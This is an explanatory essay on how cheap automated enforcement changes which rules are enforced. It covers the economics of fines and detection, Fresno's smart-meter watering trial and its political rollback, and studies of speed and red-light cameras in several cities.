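# How cheap automated enforcement changes which rules actually get enforced

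## Why are some rules enforced and others mostly ignored?

Governments, companies and other bodies that make rules rarely penalise everyone who breaks them. The enforcement gap is the difference between how many breaches happen and how many are penalised, and it is wide for many everyday rules. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on Britain's 30mph roads in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. No police force stops that large a share of drivers. The figures come from free-flowing traffic away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the Department warns against reading them as an average for the whole road network.

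The gap is also old. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (Murray, 2025) describes a survey of American district attorneys, the local public prosecutors, that the political scientist Schuyler Wallace published in 1930. Almost all of the about 300 who replied acknowledged that they never enforced many of the laws on their books, including Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and parts of the traffic code.

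Some rules are mostly ignored partly because catching and punishing a breach used to take somebody's working time at nearly every step. No agency can pursue every technical violation, which is why Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls enforcement "necessarily selective". Automated enforcement reduces the labour required. The term covers any system in which machines detect breaches, and often also identify the person and issue the penalty. Examples include speed cameras, tax computers that compare a return with an employer's records, and software that removes posts from a social network. How far such systems narrow the gap between rules and their enforcement depends on why the gap exists, and the cost of labour is only one reason.

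### From a breach to a paid penalty

When a driver runs a red light, somebody or something has to notice the breach (detection), work out who did it (identification) and hold evidence that will stand up (proof). Someone has to choose whether to act (decision), set and issue the punishment (penalty) and collect the money (collection). The driver may then contest the case (appeal).

A police officer enforcing a rule at a junction has to be there, see the car, stop it and write up the case, all of which takes staff time. At Kent Police, in south-east England, an officer who decides to report a driver fills in a Traffic Offence Report, but the force's procedure also lets officers give informal advice at the roadside instead.

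*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes how a red-light camera can replace an officer. Sensors trigger the camera when a vehicle enters the junction on red, often after a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The camera photographs the car as it enters and again inside the junction, and records the date, time and speed. Software reads the number plate, looks up the registered owner's address, then prints and posts the ticket, perhaps with a cursory human check for errors. The paper divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and for some offences a machine can now do all three.

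Automation lowers the cost of some stages of enforcement more than others. Detection becomes cheap if the breach leaves a trace that a sensor or database can record. Identification becomes cheap where something already ties the act to a name, such as a number plate, a water meter or a taxpayer number, although a plate identifies only the car's owner, who may not have been driving. Proof costs almost nothing when the rule sets a number and the reading is itself the evidence. Careless driving is harder to prove, because someone or something has to judge what careful driving would have looked like. A program can sometimes make the decision by applying a threshold, and printing a penalty costs pennies. Collection is easy if the enforcer can add the money to a bill or hold it back from a refund, but slow if it has to chase a debtor. Appeals stay expensive as long as a person has to hear them,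 and more penalties tend to bring more appeals.

Economists separate the fixed costs of enforcement, which do not depend on how many people break the rule, from costs that rise with each offender. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) gives the example of a pollution agency. Testing a lake's water costs the same however many firms pollute it, while prosecution costs more with every polluter. The marginal cost of enforcement is the cost of acting on one more breach once the system exists. It is high for roadside officers because policing is mostly wages, which made up 85 to 90% of American police costs in the 1960s, according to figures cited in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). A camera network may be expensive to buy, site and maintain, but each extra ticket adds little more than the cost of postage and a brief check.

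### What the economics predicts

Much of the later economic theory of enforcement starts from a 1968 paper by Gary Becker, in which he asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Offences do harm, but police, courts and prisons use up resources, so punishing every offender may not be worthwhile. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970, Stigler (1974) wrote that societies stop short of complete enforcement because "enforcement is costly". He thought that enough policemen could identify almost every speeding car, but that a society will normally pay for far fewer.

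Both men assume that a would-be offender weighs a gain against a risk. The expected sanction is p × f, where p is the chance of a penalty and f is its size. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected sanction of $100.

Raising p, the chance of punishment, costs money, while raising f, the size of the penalty, costs very little, at least when the penalty is a fine. The cheap way to deter is therefore to catch few people and punish them hard. Suppose a city cuts its patrols until the chance of a fine halves, and doubles the fine. The expected sanction stays the same, so people who care only about that number behave as before, and the city saves the wages. Becker saw that, for such people, repeating this step leads to a p close to zero and a very large f. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the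 best fine then equals everything the offender owns.

Nobody runs parking enforcement like that, for reasons given in the same literature. A small chance of ruin makes risk-averse people worse off, and that harm counts against the policy. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Stigler added that if the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, an assailant has no reason to stop at assault. Actual penalties are therefore far below the theoretical maximum. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote their 2005 survey, most American parking fines were under $50, and the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20% of the shortfall. Tax officials had audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. At those rates, a taxpayer who hid a dollar of tax could expect to pay about two cents, including the tax itself. Becker and Stigler were therefore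 right that detection is rare, and penalties did often exceed the harm of a single breach, but they were far too small to offset the low chance of being caught.

Becker allowed for better technology, and listed "computer control" beside fingerprinting and wiretapping among the things that make catching offenders cheaper. What the best mix looks like after such a change is clearest in Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 model. A person commits the act if its benefit to them is at least as large as the expected fine, p × f. The act costs society the harm, h, and also the expense of imposing a fine, k, whenever the state catches the offender, which makes h + pk on average. Setting the expected fine equal to that social cost and dividing by p gives the best fine:

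f = h/p + k

The best fine gets smaller as detection improves. Suppose a polluter does $10,000 of harm and each fine costs $3,000 to impose. The best fine is $23,000 if the agency catches half of all polluters and $13,000 if it catches all of them.

Cheap detection does not always justify catching everyone. Even if detection were free, imposing each fine would still cost k, and in the 1990 model the best probability of detection, p, may stay below one. In that model, extra detection improves deterrence only for acts so harmful that the right fine exceeds the offender's wealth. For less harmful acts, a larger fine deters equally well with fewer cases to process. The 2005 survey includes a result in which, if raising p were free, the best p would be one and the best fine would equal the harm, but that result comes from a model in which people dislike risk and fines cost nothing to collect.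 The two results differ because of k, so how close cheap detection should bring a government to full enforcement depends on what the later stages still cost.

If a breach carries a $200 fine and officers catch one in 200, the expected fine per breach is $1. If sensors are installed that catch 80% of breaches, the expected fine rises to $160 without a vote by any legislature. To keep it at $1, the fine itself would have to fall to $1.25. A comparable increase occurred in Fresno, California, where automated enforcement through smart water meters raised households' punishment rate from 0.1% to 14%, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023).

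If each notice costs $10 to issue and process, a fine of $1.25 would not cover that cost. Under the 1990 formula, a breach that does 95 cents of harm and has a 0.5% chance of being fined calls for a $200 fine. If the chance rises to 80%, the formula gives a fine of about $11.19, nearly all of which covers the notice. The state then spends an average of $8 on each breach that still occurs, so for 95 cents of harm it might do better not to install most of the sensors.

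Usually nobody chose the expected sanction that applied before automation, though the example treats the old $1 as if somebody had. Stigler tabulated the maximum penalties for American economic offences and found them inconsistent. A barge operator who cut freight rates, for example, could face ten times the fine of a trucker who did much the same. The old expected sanction is therefore weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted. People also may not respond to p × f as a single number. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believed the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and early studies of American felonies mostly supported this view. If it holds for petty breaches too, a likely fine of $1.25 would deter more than an unlikely one of $200.

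Enforcement also burdens the people agencies pursue, including the innocent, and Stigler complained that agencies do not fully account for this. A mistaken ticket can take up its recipient's afternoon even if the police spent almost nothing to send it.

### Gaps that cost does not explain

Some breaches go unpunished because the enforcer chooses to allow a tolerance, a margin by which people may break a rule before it acts, such as the fraction of a second allowed at a red-light camera. London's Metropolitan Police sets its speed cameras at 10% plus 2mph above the limit, or 35mph in a 30mph zone. Auto Express reports in *UK speed camera tolerances* that the margin used to be 10% plus 3mph, so the police exposed more drivers to fines without any change in the speed limit. Drivers cannot always find out the margin. Road Safety GB reported in *FOI request reveals tolerance of UK speed cameras*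 that eight British forces declined to disclose theirs for fear of encouraging people to speed.

Chief Constable Anthony Bangham wrote in *Road enforcement must be proportionate but the limit is the limit* that pursuing drivers who are 1mph over the limit "would not be proportionate or achievable". A good enough machine would make this enforcement achievable without making it any more proportionate.

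Enforcement discretion is an official's freedom to decide whether to act on a breach. In *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* (1998, a reprint of a classic article), Joseph Goldstein argued that police decisions not to act largely determine how far law enforcement reaches. Under guidance from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, driving at a relatively low speed above the limit near a school at certain times of day might justify a court summons, while a similar offence in the middle of the night might merit a fixed penalty or words of advice. According to the guidance, cameras detect a significant majority of speeding offences but take no account of mitigating factors.

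Dickinson stresses the worse side of discretion, which is that bias enters when officials who cannot pursue everyone choose whom to pursue. A camera removes the choice of which passing car to stop, but somebody still chooses the junction where it is installed. The opposite of discretion is full enforcement, which Herman Goldstein described in *Police discretion*, a paper he first delivered in 1963, as enforcing every criminal statute and city ordinance at all times against all offenders. Hartzog and colleagues think lawmakers assumed some leniency and did not write many laws with full enforcement in mind.

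Some laws are symbolic, recording a community's disapproval without much expectation that anyone will prosecute. Stigler's explanation is that legislatures find it much easier to adjust an enforcement budget than to amend a statute, so a public that does not regard drinking or ordinary speeding as serious can keep the law and underfund its enforcement. On this account, a low rate of detection is a policy, and cheap detection reverses it without a vote unless lawmakers respond by changing the fine, the tolerance or the law itself.

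Some neglect of this sort is harmful. Murray's history describes times and places where prosecutors systematically left lynching, domestic violence and crimes by police officers unpunished. Sensors alone would not have changed this, because evidence has little effect when prosecutors do not want to use it.

Much enforcement also begins only after a complaint. Stigler observed that the state leaves people to detect minor offences against themselves, such as shoplifting or simple trespass, and to bear much of the burden of prosecution. This works tolerably when the victim knows what happened and who did it, which Polinsky and Shavell give as a reason contract law relies on private suits. It works badly when victims never learn of the breach or lose too little to bother. Technology can help by making it easier to complain. *Surveillance deputies*, an article about ordinary people who carry out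 surveillance for the state, discusses Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, whose users volunteer recordings to the police. In such cases, the police get the evidence only because a householder thought the matter worth reporting.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If enforcers ignored breaches mainly because each one took an hour of somebody's time, cheap detection should shrink the enforcement gap wherever it is installed. If the main causes were tolerances, discretion, symbolism and silence, the gap should shrink only where a machine can record the breach and somebody in authority wants the penalties. In that case, people whose breaches leave a clear digital record will be penalized, while those who break equally serious rules in ways that are harder to measure will mostly carry on as before.

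## What happens when breaches become almost free to detect?

Fresno, California, ran something close to a direct test in the summer of 2018. For three months, its water utility enforced lawn-watering rules with smart meters at some homes and human inspectors at others, assigned by lottery. Browne and colleagues published their study of the trial in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

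Since the mid-1990s Fresno had allowed outdoor watering on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time inspectors looked for breaches and issued 3,113 fines in 2016. Browne and colleagues estimate that 68% of households broke the rules at least once between July and September of that year, and that the city issued warnings or fines for 0.4% of breaches, counting each hour a household was in breach separately. This rate understates how strictly the inspectors enforced the rules, because the city punished only a household's first breach in any month. A household that ran its sprinklers on ten forbidden nights in July could receive at most one notice.

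Detection had been cheap for some time before the trial. By 2013 the city had put smart meters in all of its 114,508 single-family homes, and they transmitted a reading every fifteen minutes. Staff used the readings to pick out suspicious addresses, according to *Actions related to a Pilot Program for Automated Enforcement*, a utility analyst's report to the city council (Burns, 2018). They could issue a notice only if an inspector then went to the house and saw the breach, a requirement the trial removed.

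### A rule that a meter can measure

Fresno's rule covered sprinklers and hoses, but a water meter records only a property's total water use, indoors and outdoors. In October 2017 the council therefore defined "excessive water use" as more than 300 gallons in an hour when outdoor watering was forbidden. The utility presumed that anyone who used more than that was watering outdoors.

An hourly limit of 300 gallons can flag households that haven't broken the watering rule and miss some that have. A burst pipe can push a house over the limit without a sprinkler running, while somebody who waters a small flower bed on the wrong night breaks the rule but uses far less than 300 gallons. The hourly figure also doesn't measure a household's total use. Craig Scharton, a former council member facing $225 in fines, told the local television station ABC30 that watering his fruit trees on Saturdays might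 take him over the limit for an hour but not over a day or a week.

Most of Fresno's other water rules remained as hard to enforce as before. The City of Fresno's *Water Conservation Appeal* page lists 18 restrictions, including bans on hosing down driveways, letting sprinklers run onto the pavement and automatically changing hotel towels every day. Meter readings can detect few of these violations. The 68% figure is the share of households that went over 300 gallons, a limit the council adopted the following year, so the share that watered on forbidden nights in 2016 could have been higher or lower.

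### What the trial found

The researchers divided the city's single-family homes into twelve groups. Three groups stayed under inspectors and nine moved to automated enforcement, with a limit of 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. Under inspectors and under each automated limit, one group faced the standard fines, one faced half and one faced a quarter. The standard schedule was a warning for the first month with a breach, then $50, $100 and $200 for later ones. The comparison group, with inspectors and standard fines, had 45% of households, and each of the others had 5%. Burns said most homes stayed under inspectors because the utility had limited capacity to follow up more notices and fines.

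In June, the city sent every household a letter stating its enforcement method and fines. It sent another letter within days of a breach, and for households under automated enforcement this letter gave the hour and the number of gallons. Browne and colleagues analysed 88,904 households. They counted the 0.5% who opted out as members of their original groups, so that the departures would not bias the comparison.

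Automation raised the share of households that received a warning from 2% to about 36%, and the share that received a fine from 0.1% to 14.3%. The average household under inspectors spent 3.7 hours a month above 300 gallons at forbidden times. Automation cut this by 17%, to 3.1 hours. Water use fell by 2.9% (standard error 0.5 percentage points). Arnold Ventures' *A Three-Month Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Enforcement*, a review by one of the study's funders, converts this to 17 gallons per household per day. Use during permitted hours hardly changed, so households did not simply move their watering to those hours.

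These averages understate the effect of the rule the council had adopted, because two-thirds of the automated households had a looser limit. Averaging the study's results across the three fine schedules gives this comparison with the group under inspectors and standard fines:

| Hourly limit | Households fined | Fall in hours above 300 gallons | Fall in water use | Extra households complaining per month, per 1,000 |
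|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 gallons | 27% | 25% | 5.3% | 15 |
| 500 gallons | 11% | 17% | 2.4% | 6 |
| 700 gallons | 4% | 9% | 1.1% | 2 |

The choice of limit mattered a great deal, even though detection cost almost nothing at any level. Raising it from 300 to 500 gallons cut the extra complaints by more than half, but it cut the water savings by about as much, so the city could not have avoided the complaints and kept the savings just by being more lenient.

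Punishment also rose much faster than compliance, so Fresno narrowed its enforcement gap mainly by penalising more people who broke the rule, and only secondarily by persuading people to keep it. About 44% of households still exceeded even the 300-gallon limit at a forbidden time at least once a month, compared with 51% under inspectors.

The size of the fine seemed to matter little. A household facing $12.50 for its second month of breaches behaved much like one facing $50, which fits the old belief that a likely penalty deters better than a large one. The evidence on fine size is weaker than the evidence on detection, though. At each of the three limits, households with full fines saved the most water. They saved 3.9% on average, compared with 2.3% for those on quarter fines. That difference could be chance, or it could be a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. The fines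 were also easy to overlook, because the city levied them in only two of the three months and put them on the following month's water bill.

The threat of enforcement had some effect by itself. In July, before the city had issued any fines, households under automated enforcement used 1.5% less water than the comparison group, and by September the difference had grown to 4%. The effect of the individual letters is less clear. Within two weeks of each warning or fine, a household's water use fell below what it had been a month before the breach. But use had also jumped just before the breach, as it would with a leak or a special event, and some of that increase would have disappeared without any letter. Because the lottery assigned enforcement methods, not letters, it can't show how much of the drop the letters caused.

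### Who complained, and about what

Browne and colleagues report that automation increased calls to complain about or dispute enforcement by 1,102%, but the results table in their 2023 working paper implies a rise of about 640%. In that table, 0.12% of households under inspectors called to complain in a given month, compared with 0.92% of households under automated enforcement.

Wealthier households and heavy water users made a disproportionate share of the extra calls. Automation reduced water use by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor neighbourhoods, so larger cutbacks do not explain why the richer ones complained more. Heavy users were more likely to go over the limit and so had more to complain about. City officials told the researchers that many customers also rang their council members.

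The utility logged 1,370 complaints and disputes between July and September. A quarter were general complaints about a notice, and another 303 callers asked for a review of the notice or the meter reading. Pools, ponds and home spas accounted for 176 disputes, which is to be expected when total flow is used to detect lawn watering. Staff recorded only 14 calls as claims that the customer had followed the watering schedule, and 15 as claims that the customer had been away from home. They recorded one reason per call, so the vaguer categories may contain more such claims.

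People seem to have disliked automated enforcement itself, as well as the number of penalties. Among households that received a warning, those monitored automatically were about 50% more likely to call than those monitored by inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors issued notices only for breaches they had seen, and a household has less to dispute when water is visibly running down the street. Some callers objected to the city's use of their meter data, and some council members raised the prospect of "Big Brother" policies.

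### How Fresno stopped fining people by meter

During the trial, the utility suspended penalties from 1 to 12 August to work through a backlog of calls. It still moved every customer to automated enforcement in October. The policy at that point set a limit of 300 gallons, and fines rose to $200 (The Business Journal, 2018). This was the strictest of the nine automated versions, and only one household in twenty had faced it over the summer.

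The phone lines jammed, and according to Burns (2019), in *Actions related to updating water conservation measures*, the utility brought field staff into the office to answer calls and suspended all the field services of its conservation programme. Residents had been able to request leak checks and help resetting sprinkler timers, so issuing so many penalties took away some of the help they needed to avoid further ones.

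ABC30's *Fresno expected to roll back water fines for October* (2018) reported that, according to council member Garry Bredefeld, residents who had not been home for weeks were receiving fines. The meters could still have been right, because a timer can run the sprinklers and a pipe can leak while nobody is home. But a resident who could not get through to the utility had no easy way to find out whether the meter was wrong.

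On 1 November 2018 the council stopped all fines based on meter data. The resolution's sponsors and the mayor also wanted the city to dismiss those issued since 1 October, according to ONME News (2018). Browne and colleagues date the moratorium to the day after the trial ended, which fits the 1 October date better than the November vote.

The citywide switch in October put the comparison group under automated enforcement too, which complicates one of the study's findings. Households from the automated groups used about 292 gallons a month less than the comparison group in October and November, and Browne and colleagues treat this as a lasting effect of the trial. But October's difference is between households with three months' experience of the system and households new to it. From December to February the estimated saving was only 50 gallons a month, with a standard error of 33, so it may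 have been zero.

In April 2019 the council raised the limit to 400 gallons, allowed an extra hour of morning watering and let each household exceed the limit on one day a month without penalty. It also halved the fines, lowering the maximum from $200 to $100. Burns had recommended the cut partly because the trial found that the size of a fine made little difference.

Browne and colleagues write that the new rules "effectively" disallowed automated enforcement, but city records show a plan to bring it back. The utility would send notices without fines for a year, and fines would start in May 2020 if the council agreed. Inspectors could still fine people for breaches they saw, as the utility's director confirmed to the council (ABC30, *Fresno's watering rules are changing*, 2019).

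The utility judged the pandemic a bad time to ask for more fines and waited until October 2024. Burns (2024), in *Actions related to updating water conservation measures*, then told the council that without meter-based fines the city had "no effective mechanism" for enforcing its water rules. The council postponed the matter, and did so again when Burns (2024) repeated the request in December. The City of Fresno's *2025 Water Shortage Contingency Plan* (2026), adopted in June 2026, still rules out fines based on meter data alone, though the meters continue to flag excessive use and prompt notices.

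### How far Fresno's experience generalises

In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a comment on the study, Peter Van Doren suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy", because the law itself satisfies the activists who wanted it. This would explain why the council kept the three-day watering schedule and the inspectors' fines, and dropped only the method that would have caught most offenders. But the council also acted after a month in which the utility applied its harshest settings to everyone and could not answer the phone. The trial does not rule out that the council would have kept the method if the utility had introduced it more slowly and with more staff.

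Fresno was also an unusually hostile place to try it. A taxpayers' association sued in 2006 to stop the city from installing residential meters. Four years later the charter still barred the city from using smart meters for billing, and Fresno relented only when state and federal authorities threatened to withhold some of its water. A city whose residents had never fought over meters might have received fewer complaints. The trial itself probably added complaints, since some callers objected to the random assignment of limits and fines.

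Because the pilot lasted only three months, it may understate the water savings from a permanent programme. Many people set a sprinkler timer at the start of summer and leave it alone, and few would replace a lawn because of such a short pilot. Browne and colleagues expect larger effects from a permanent programme for these reasons, but their trial could not test this.

The lottery gives good evidence that meter-based enforcement caused both the fall in water use and the rise in complaints in Fresno that summer. It doesn't give good evidence about the political effects, because there was only one council and no comparison city. Traffic cameras, which some governments have also banned, offer many more cases to study.

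## What have traffic cameras changed?

Cameras outside schools produced 68% of the speeding citations (51,721 of 76,316) that the court clerk's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, processed between January and March 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade school cameras now issuing far more speeding tickets than police do* (2026). Police officers wrote the rest, including 3,531 for speeding in school zones.

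The court figures probably understate the change, because a camera first produces a $100 notice, which becomes a court citation only if it goes unpaid. The county's own cameras, which cover schools outside city limits, issued 252,873 notices from December 2024 to July 2025, or about 31,600 a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Speed-zone cameras outside Miami-Dade schools are generating over $2M a month*. In all of 2022, county police wrote nearly 2,500 school-zone citations, according to Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to enforcement of school zone speed limits* (2023), which also notes that while an officer deals with one speeding driver, others can speed past.

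### Why a camera ticket is cheap

A conventional speeding charge has to name the driver, but a photograph of a number plate identifies only the car. Many legislatures therefore let the authorities fine the registered owner, whoever was driving. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) reports that officials in Říčany, a commuter town outside Prague, send tickets to owners because the procedure is much simpler. About 80% of owners pay straight away, which ends the case. An owner who doesn't pay faces a kind of trial and may get a larger fine for something an unidentified driver did. This goes further than shifting the burden of proof to the accused, because the owner can lose even if somebody else was driving.

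In return, the penalty is milder. Czech authorities can't put penalty points on the licence of an owner who may not have been driving, so the owner only pays a fine. Driving more than 40km/h over the limit does carry points, and the authorities handle it under a separate procedure. The cheapest kind of enforcement therefore doesn't cover the most serious speeding.

In 2022, after some debate over whether owner liability was legal, Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed the state to fine vehicle owners, according to *Behavioral responses to fines* (Ferro, 2026), a study of speed cameras in Bogotá.

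In the US state of Georgia, camera tickets are civil citations that stay off a driver's criminal record. But the state won't renew the car's registration until someone pays, and it recorded almost 125,000 unpaid violations in 2024 (Amy, 2025, *Georgia has made $112 million from speed cameras in school zones*). In Miami-Dade, thousands of drivers have had their licences suspended over unpaid $100 tickets, according to the Miami Herald. A penalty that starts out milder than a police ticket can become severe for someone who can't pay or never opens the letter.

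Florida also lets counties hire private companies to run the cameras and pay them out of the fines. RedSpeed, which won Miami-Dade's contract in 2024, received about $3.6 million of the roughly $17 million that drivers paid in the first eight months. The state received $4 million, schools nearly $3 million, and the Sheriff's Office and county commissioners' public safety projects about $6.5 million. Police still have to review the footage and approve each violation, so each additional ticket still costs money, but the fines more than cover it.

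This arrangement gives both the company and the county a financial interest in drivers continuing to speed. The $26 million that Miami-Dade has budgeted for commissioners' safety projects depends on the cameras meeting their revenue targets, and one commissioner has already raised concerns about a shortfall. In Georgia, RedSpeed and another operator, Blue Line Solutions, gave around $500,000 to political campaigns in recent years. None of this shows that anyone puts cameras in the wrong places to make money, but it makes the suspicion hard to dispel, even when a camera stands on a dangerous road.

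### What cameras see and miss

Cameras are well suited to enforcing rules about where a car is, when it is there and how fast it is going. They can catch drivers who speed, run red lights or use bus lanes, and image recognition can detect drivers holding phones or not wearing seat belts.

Cameras that detect more kinds of violations may improve safety. *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* compares two generations of cameras at road junctions in a large Chinese city. The older cameras take a picture when triggered and detect only a few kinds of violations. The newer ones record video continuously and use machine learning to detect more. Accidents fell near the newer cameras, and stayed lower, compared with junctions that had older cameras or none. Part of the benefit may come from the continuous video, which also helps investigators work out what caused an accident.

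Drunkenness and fatigue are harder to measure, and a fixed camera covers only its own stretch of road. Toronto had 150 speed cameras for about 1,100 zones where it could use them, according to the City of Toronto's *Updates on Vision Zero Road Safety Initiatives* (2026).

A camera can also correctly record an event that isn't a breach of the law. Miami-Dade's school buses carried cameras to catch drivers who passed a stopped bus. The sheriff suspended the programme in 2025 after journalists found that some tickets had gone to drivers on the far side of a fixed median, who had no duty to stop. David Goodhue (2026) reported in the Miami Herald that the operator, BusPatrol, had also posted notices with the wrong fine or ticket number, and that a judge had thrown out 5,400 violations that drivers were contesting. Officials never turned another 40,000 uncontested violations into court citations,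 which cost the school district about $10 million in potential revenue.

The county's speed cameras appear to have a better record. Drivers who appealed got only 531 of the 252,873 notices dismissed. That may be because the readings are accurate, or because few people think a $100 ticket is worth contesting.

Authorities may let most speeding offences go even when cameras detect nearly all of them. In the town of Říčany, cameras time every car as it enters and leaves a zone several hundred metres long, then work out its average speed. They recorded 26 million rides between August 2014 and August 2018. Dušek and Traxler's averages imply that about 3.5 million of those rides were over the limit, but the town sent only about 56,000 tickets, or roughly one for every sixty speeding rides. The main reason is that the police decided to act only on measured speeds at least 14 km/h over the limit,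 and they didn't tell the public.

### Do police stop fewer drivers?

Supporters often present cameras as a way to reduce roadside stops, which can involve racial profiling and sometimes turn violent. There is very little evidence on whether cameras reduce these stops.

According to Streetsblog USA's *Is Automated Enforcement Making U.S. Cities Safer or Just Raising Revenue?*, the Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American advocacy group, expects cameras to add fines without removing police stops, because if a camera takes over speeding, officers can still stop drivers for other offences. The US Supreme Court allows officers to stop a driver for a minor traffic offence even when they really want to investigate something else, such as what is inside the car.

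Miami-Dade's figures are compatible with this view but don't test it. Officers there wrote more school-zone citations in three months of 2026 than the county police wrote in all of 2022, but the 2026 figure also includes city forces. In Toronto, camera revenue paid for 18 traffic officers, at C$3.9 million a year. Their unit issued close to 42,000 tickets in 2025, including 14,500 for speeding.

Researchers can't tell from speeding ticket totals whether officers stopped fewer people after cameras arrived or found other reasons to stop them. To find out, they would need counts of stops by offence from before and after the cameras arrived, and similar counts from places without cameras.

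### Do cameras prevent crashes?

The evidence on road safety is much better, although it is easy to misread. Authorities tend to install cameras where there have been many crashes, and the number of crashes often falls after an unusually bad year even without a camera. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate the camera's effect.

New York City installed about 2,000 speed cameras in stages between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) used the staggered dates to separate the cameras' effect from citywide trends, combining records of 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries with data on 18 million tickets. Cameras reduced collisions by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5% a month, for cumulative falls of 30% and 16% over seven months. The cumulative figures are what the monthly falls would produce if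 they compounded. If they did, collisions were 30% lower after seven months, but the average reduction over the period was smaller.

Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) found that injuries fell by only about half as much as collisions, so many of the crashes that cameras prevented probably would not have hurt anyone. Violations dropped sharply from the second month. The effects were largest in Manhattan and Brooklyn and in areas with heavier traffic. The city's cameras operate only in school zones, so the results may not carry over to motorways or rural roads. The study also includes only collisions reported to the police.

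*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) estimated a smaller effect in England. After adjusting for differences between sites with and without cameras, it found about 15% fewer collisions at camera sites. Together, the two studies are good evidence that cameras improve safety, though the size of the benefit varies.

### What a ticket teaches a driver

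Part of the benefit comes from drivers who slow down after a ticket. RedSpeed told the Miami Herald that nine in ten drivers who receive a notice don't get a second, and offered this as proof that its cameras work. Without a comparison group, this is weak proof, because many of those drivers might never have sped past a camera again anyway.

Říčany's secret tolerance made it possible to compare ticketed and unticketed drivers. A car doing 13km/h over the limit got no ticket, while one doing 15km/h over did. Drivers didn't know the threshold, so those just below it should have been much like those just above it. Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed over four months and compared how the two groups drove in a later four-month period.

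A ticket cut the share of rides over the speed limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%. Drivers slowed down as soon as the ticket arrived and were still driving more slowly two years later. They also slowed down in other camera zones, and Dušek and Traxler found no sign that they made up the time by speeding on unmonitored roads.

The size of the fine mattered much less. The fine rose from 900 to 1,900 Czech crowns (about $40 to $85) at 23km/h over the limit. On average, the larger fine had no statistically significant extra effect. It did make a difference on rides in conditions that favoured speeding, so it may have restrained some of the fastest driving. This broadly agrees with Fresno, where the size of water fines also seemed to matter little.

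When ticketed drivers changed their speed, they mostly slowed to slightly below the legal limit. If they had worked out the tolerance, many would have settled just below 14km/h over the limit. They had learned that the town enforced its limits, but not how leniently. This supports the British police forces that keep their margins secret, though a driver might still reasonably object to a threshold that officials won't reveal.

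Bogotá also has a hidden tolerance, but its cameras are easy to spot. The city marks them with signs and brightly painted poles, and drivers know speed isn't enforced elsewhere. Ferro studied 157,245 vehicles that exceeded the limit at a camera in late 2024. A ticket reduced a vehicle's chance of being caught speeding again by 77%, close to the Czech figure. But it had no detectable effect on motorcyclists, and motorcycles were involved in 68.5% of the city's fatal crashes that year.

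Ferro then looked at crashes anywhere in Bogotá, to test how people drove when they weren't near a camera, and found no significant change. This is weak evidence against cameras, partly because the estimate is imprecise. About 3.6% of unticketed vehicles crashed during the follow-up period, and the margin of error runs from a fall in crashes of roughly three-quarters to a rise of about two-thirds, so a ticket could have prevented a third of crashes without the study detecting it. The study also measures how one ticket affects one vehicle, whereas the New York study measures how a camera affects everyone driving near it. Ferro cites earlier work that found installing Bogotá's cameras reduced crashes.

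Ferro's paper claims that the effect of a speeding ticket in Bogotá depends on the vehicle owner's wealth, but its crash results by vehicle price seem too noisy to rely on. Among owners of vehicles above the median price, tickets reduced both speeding and crashes. Among owners of cheaper vehicles, speeding did not change detectably and crashes increased. Every ticket costs the same, about half a month's minimum wage, and Ferro suggests that people reject a penalty they consider unfair. However, the estimated fall in crashes among the more expensive vehicles was 3.9 percentage points, when only 1.5% of the unticketed vehicles in that group crashed.

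### Who pays in Chicago

The evidence is firmer that camera fines burden poorer people more. Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago analysed Chicago's red-light and speed-camera tickets from 2016 to 2019. Mostly Black and Latino areas received more tickets per household, and cameras nearer freeways issued more tickets, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*.

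Speed cameras don't detect a driver's race, so the racial disparity in tickets must come from factors such as where the cameras are, how the roads are built and who drives on them. The pattern near freeways suggests that road type matters. A driver on a wide road that encourages speeding is more likely to get a ticket than an equally careful driver on a narrow one.

Late fees widen the gap. Nearly half of low-income residents' tickets picked up extra charges before they were paid, compared with 17% of upper-income drivers' tickets. The charges could raise a $35 ticket to $85 and a $100 ticket to $244. These figures come from *Lightfoot admits speed cameras hurt low-income Chicagoans more*, an account of the study by the Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

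Larger fines probably make this worse. *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* (2025), a study of speeding tickets, estimates that a 10% increase in the fine lowers the share of people who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points. If a larger fine also deters little additional speeding, as in Říčany, its main effects are more money for the government and more late payers.

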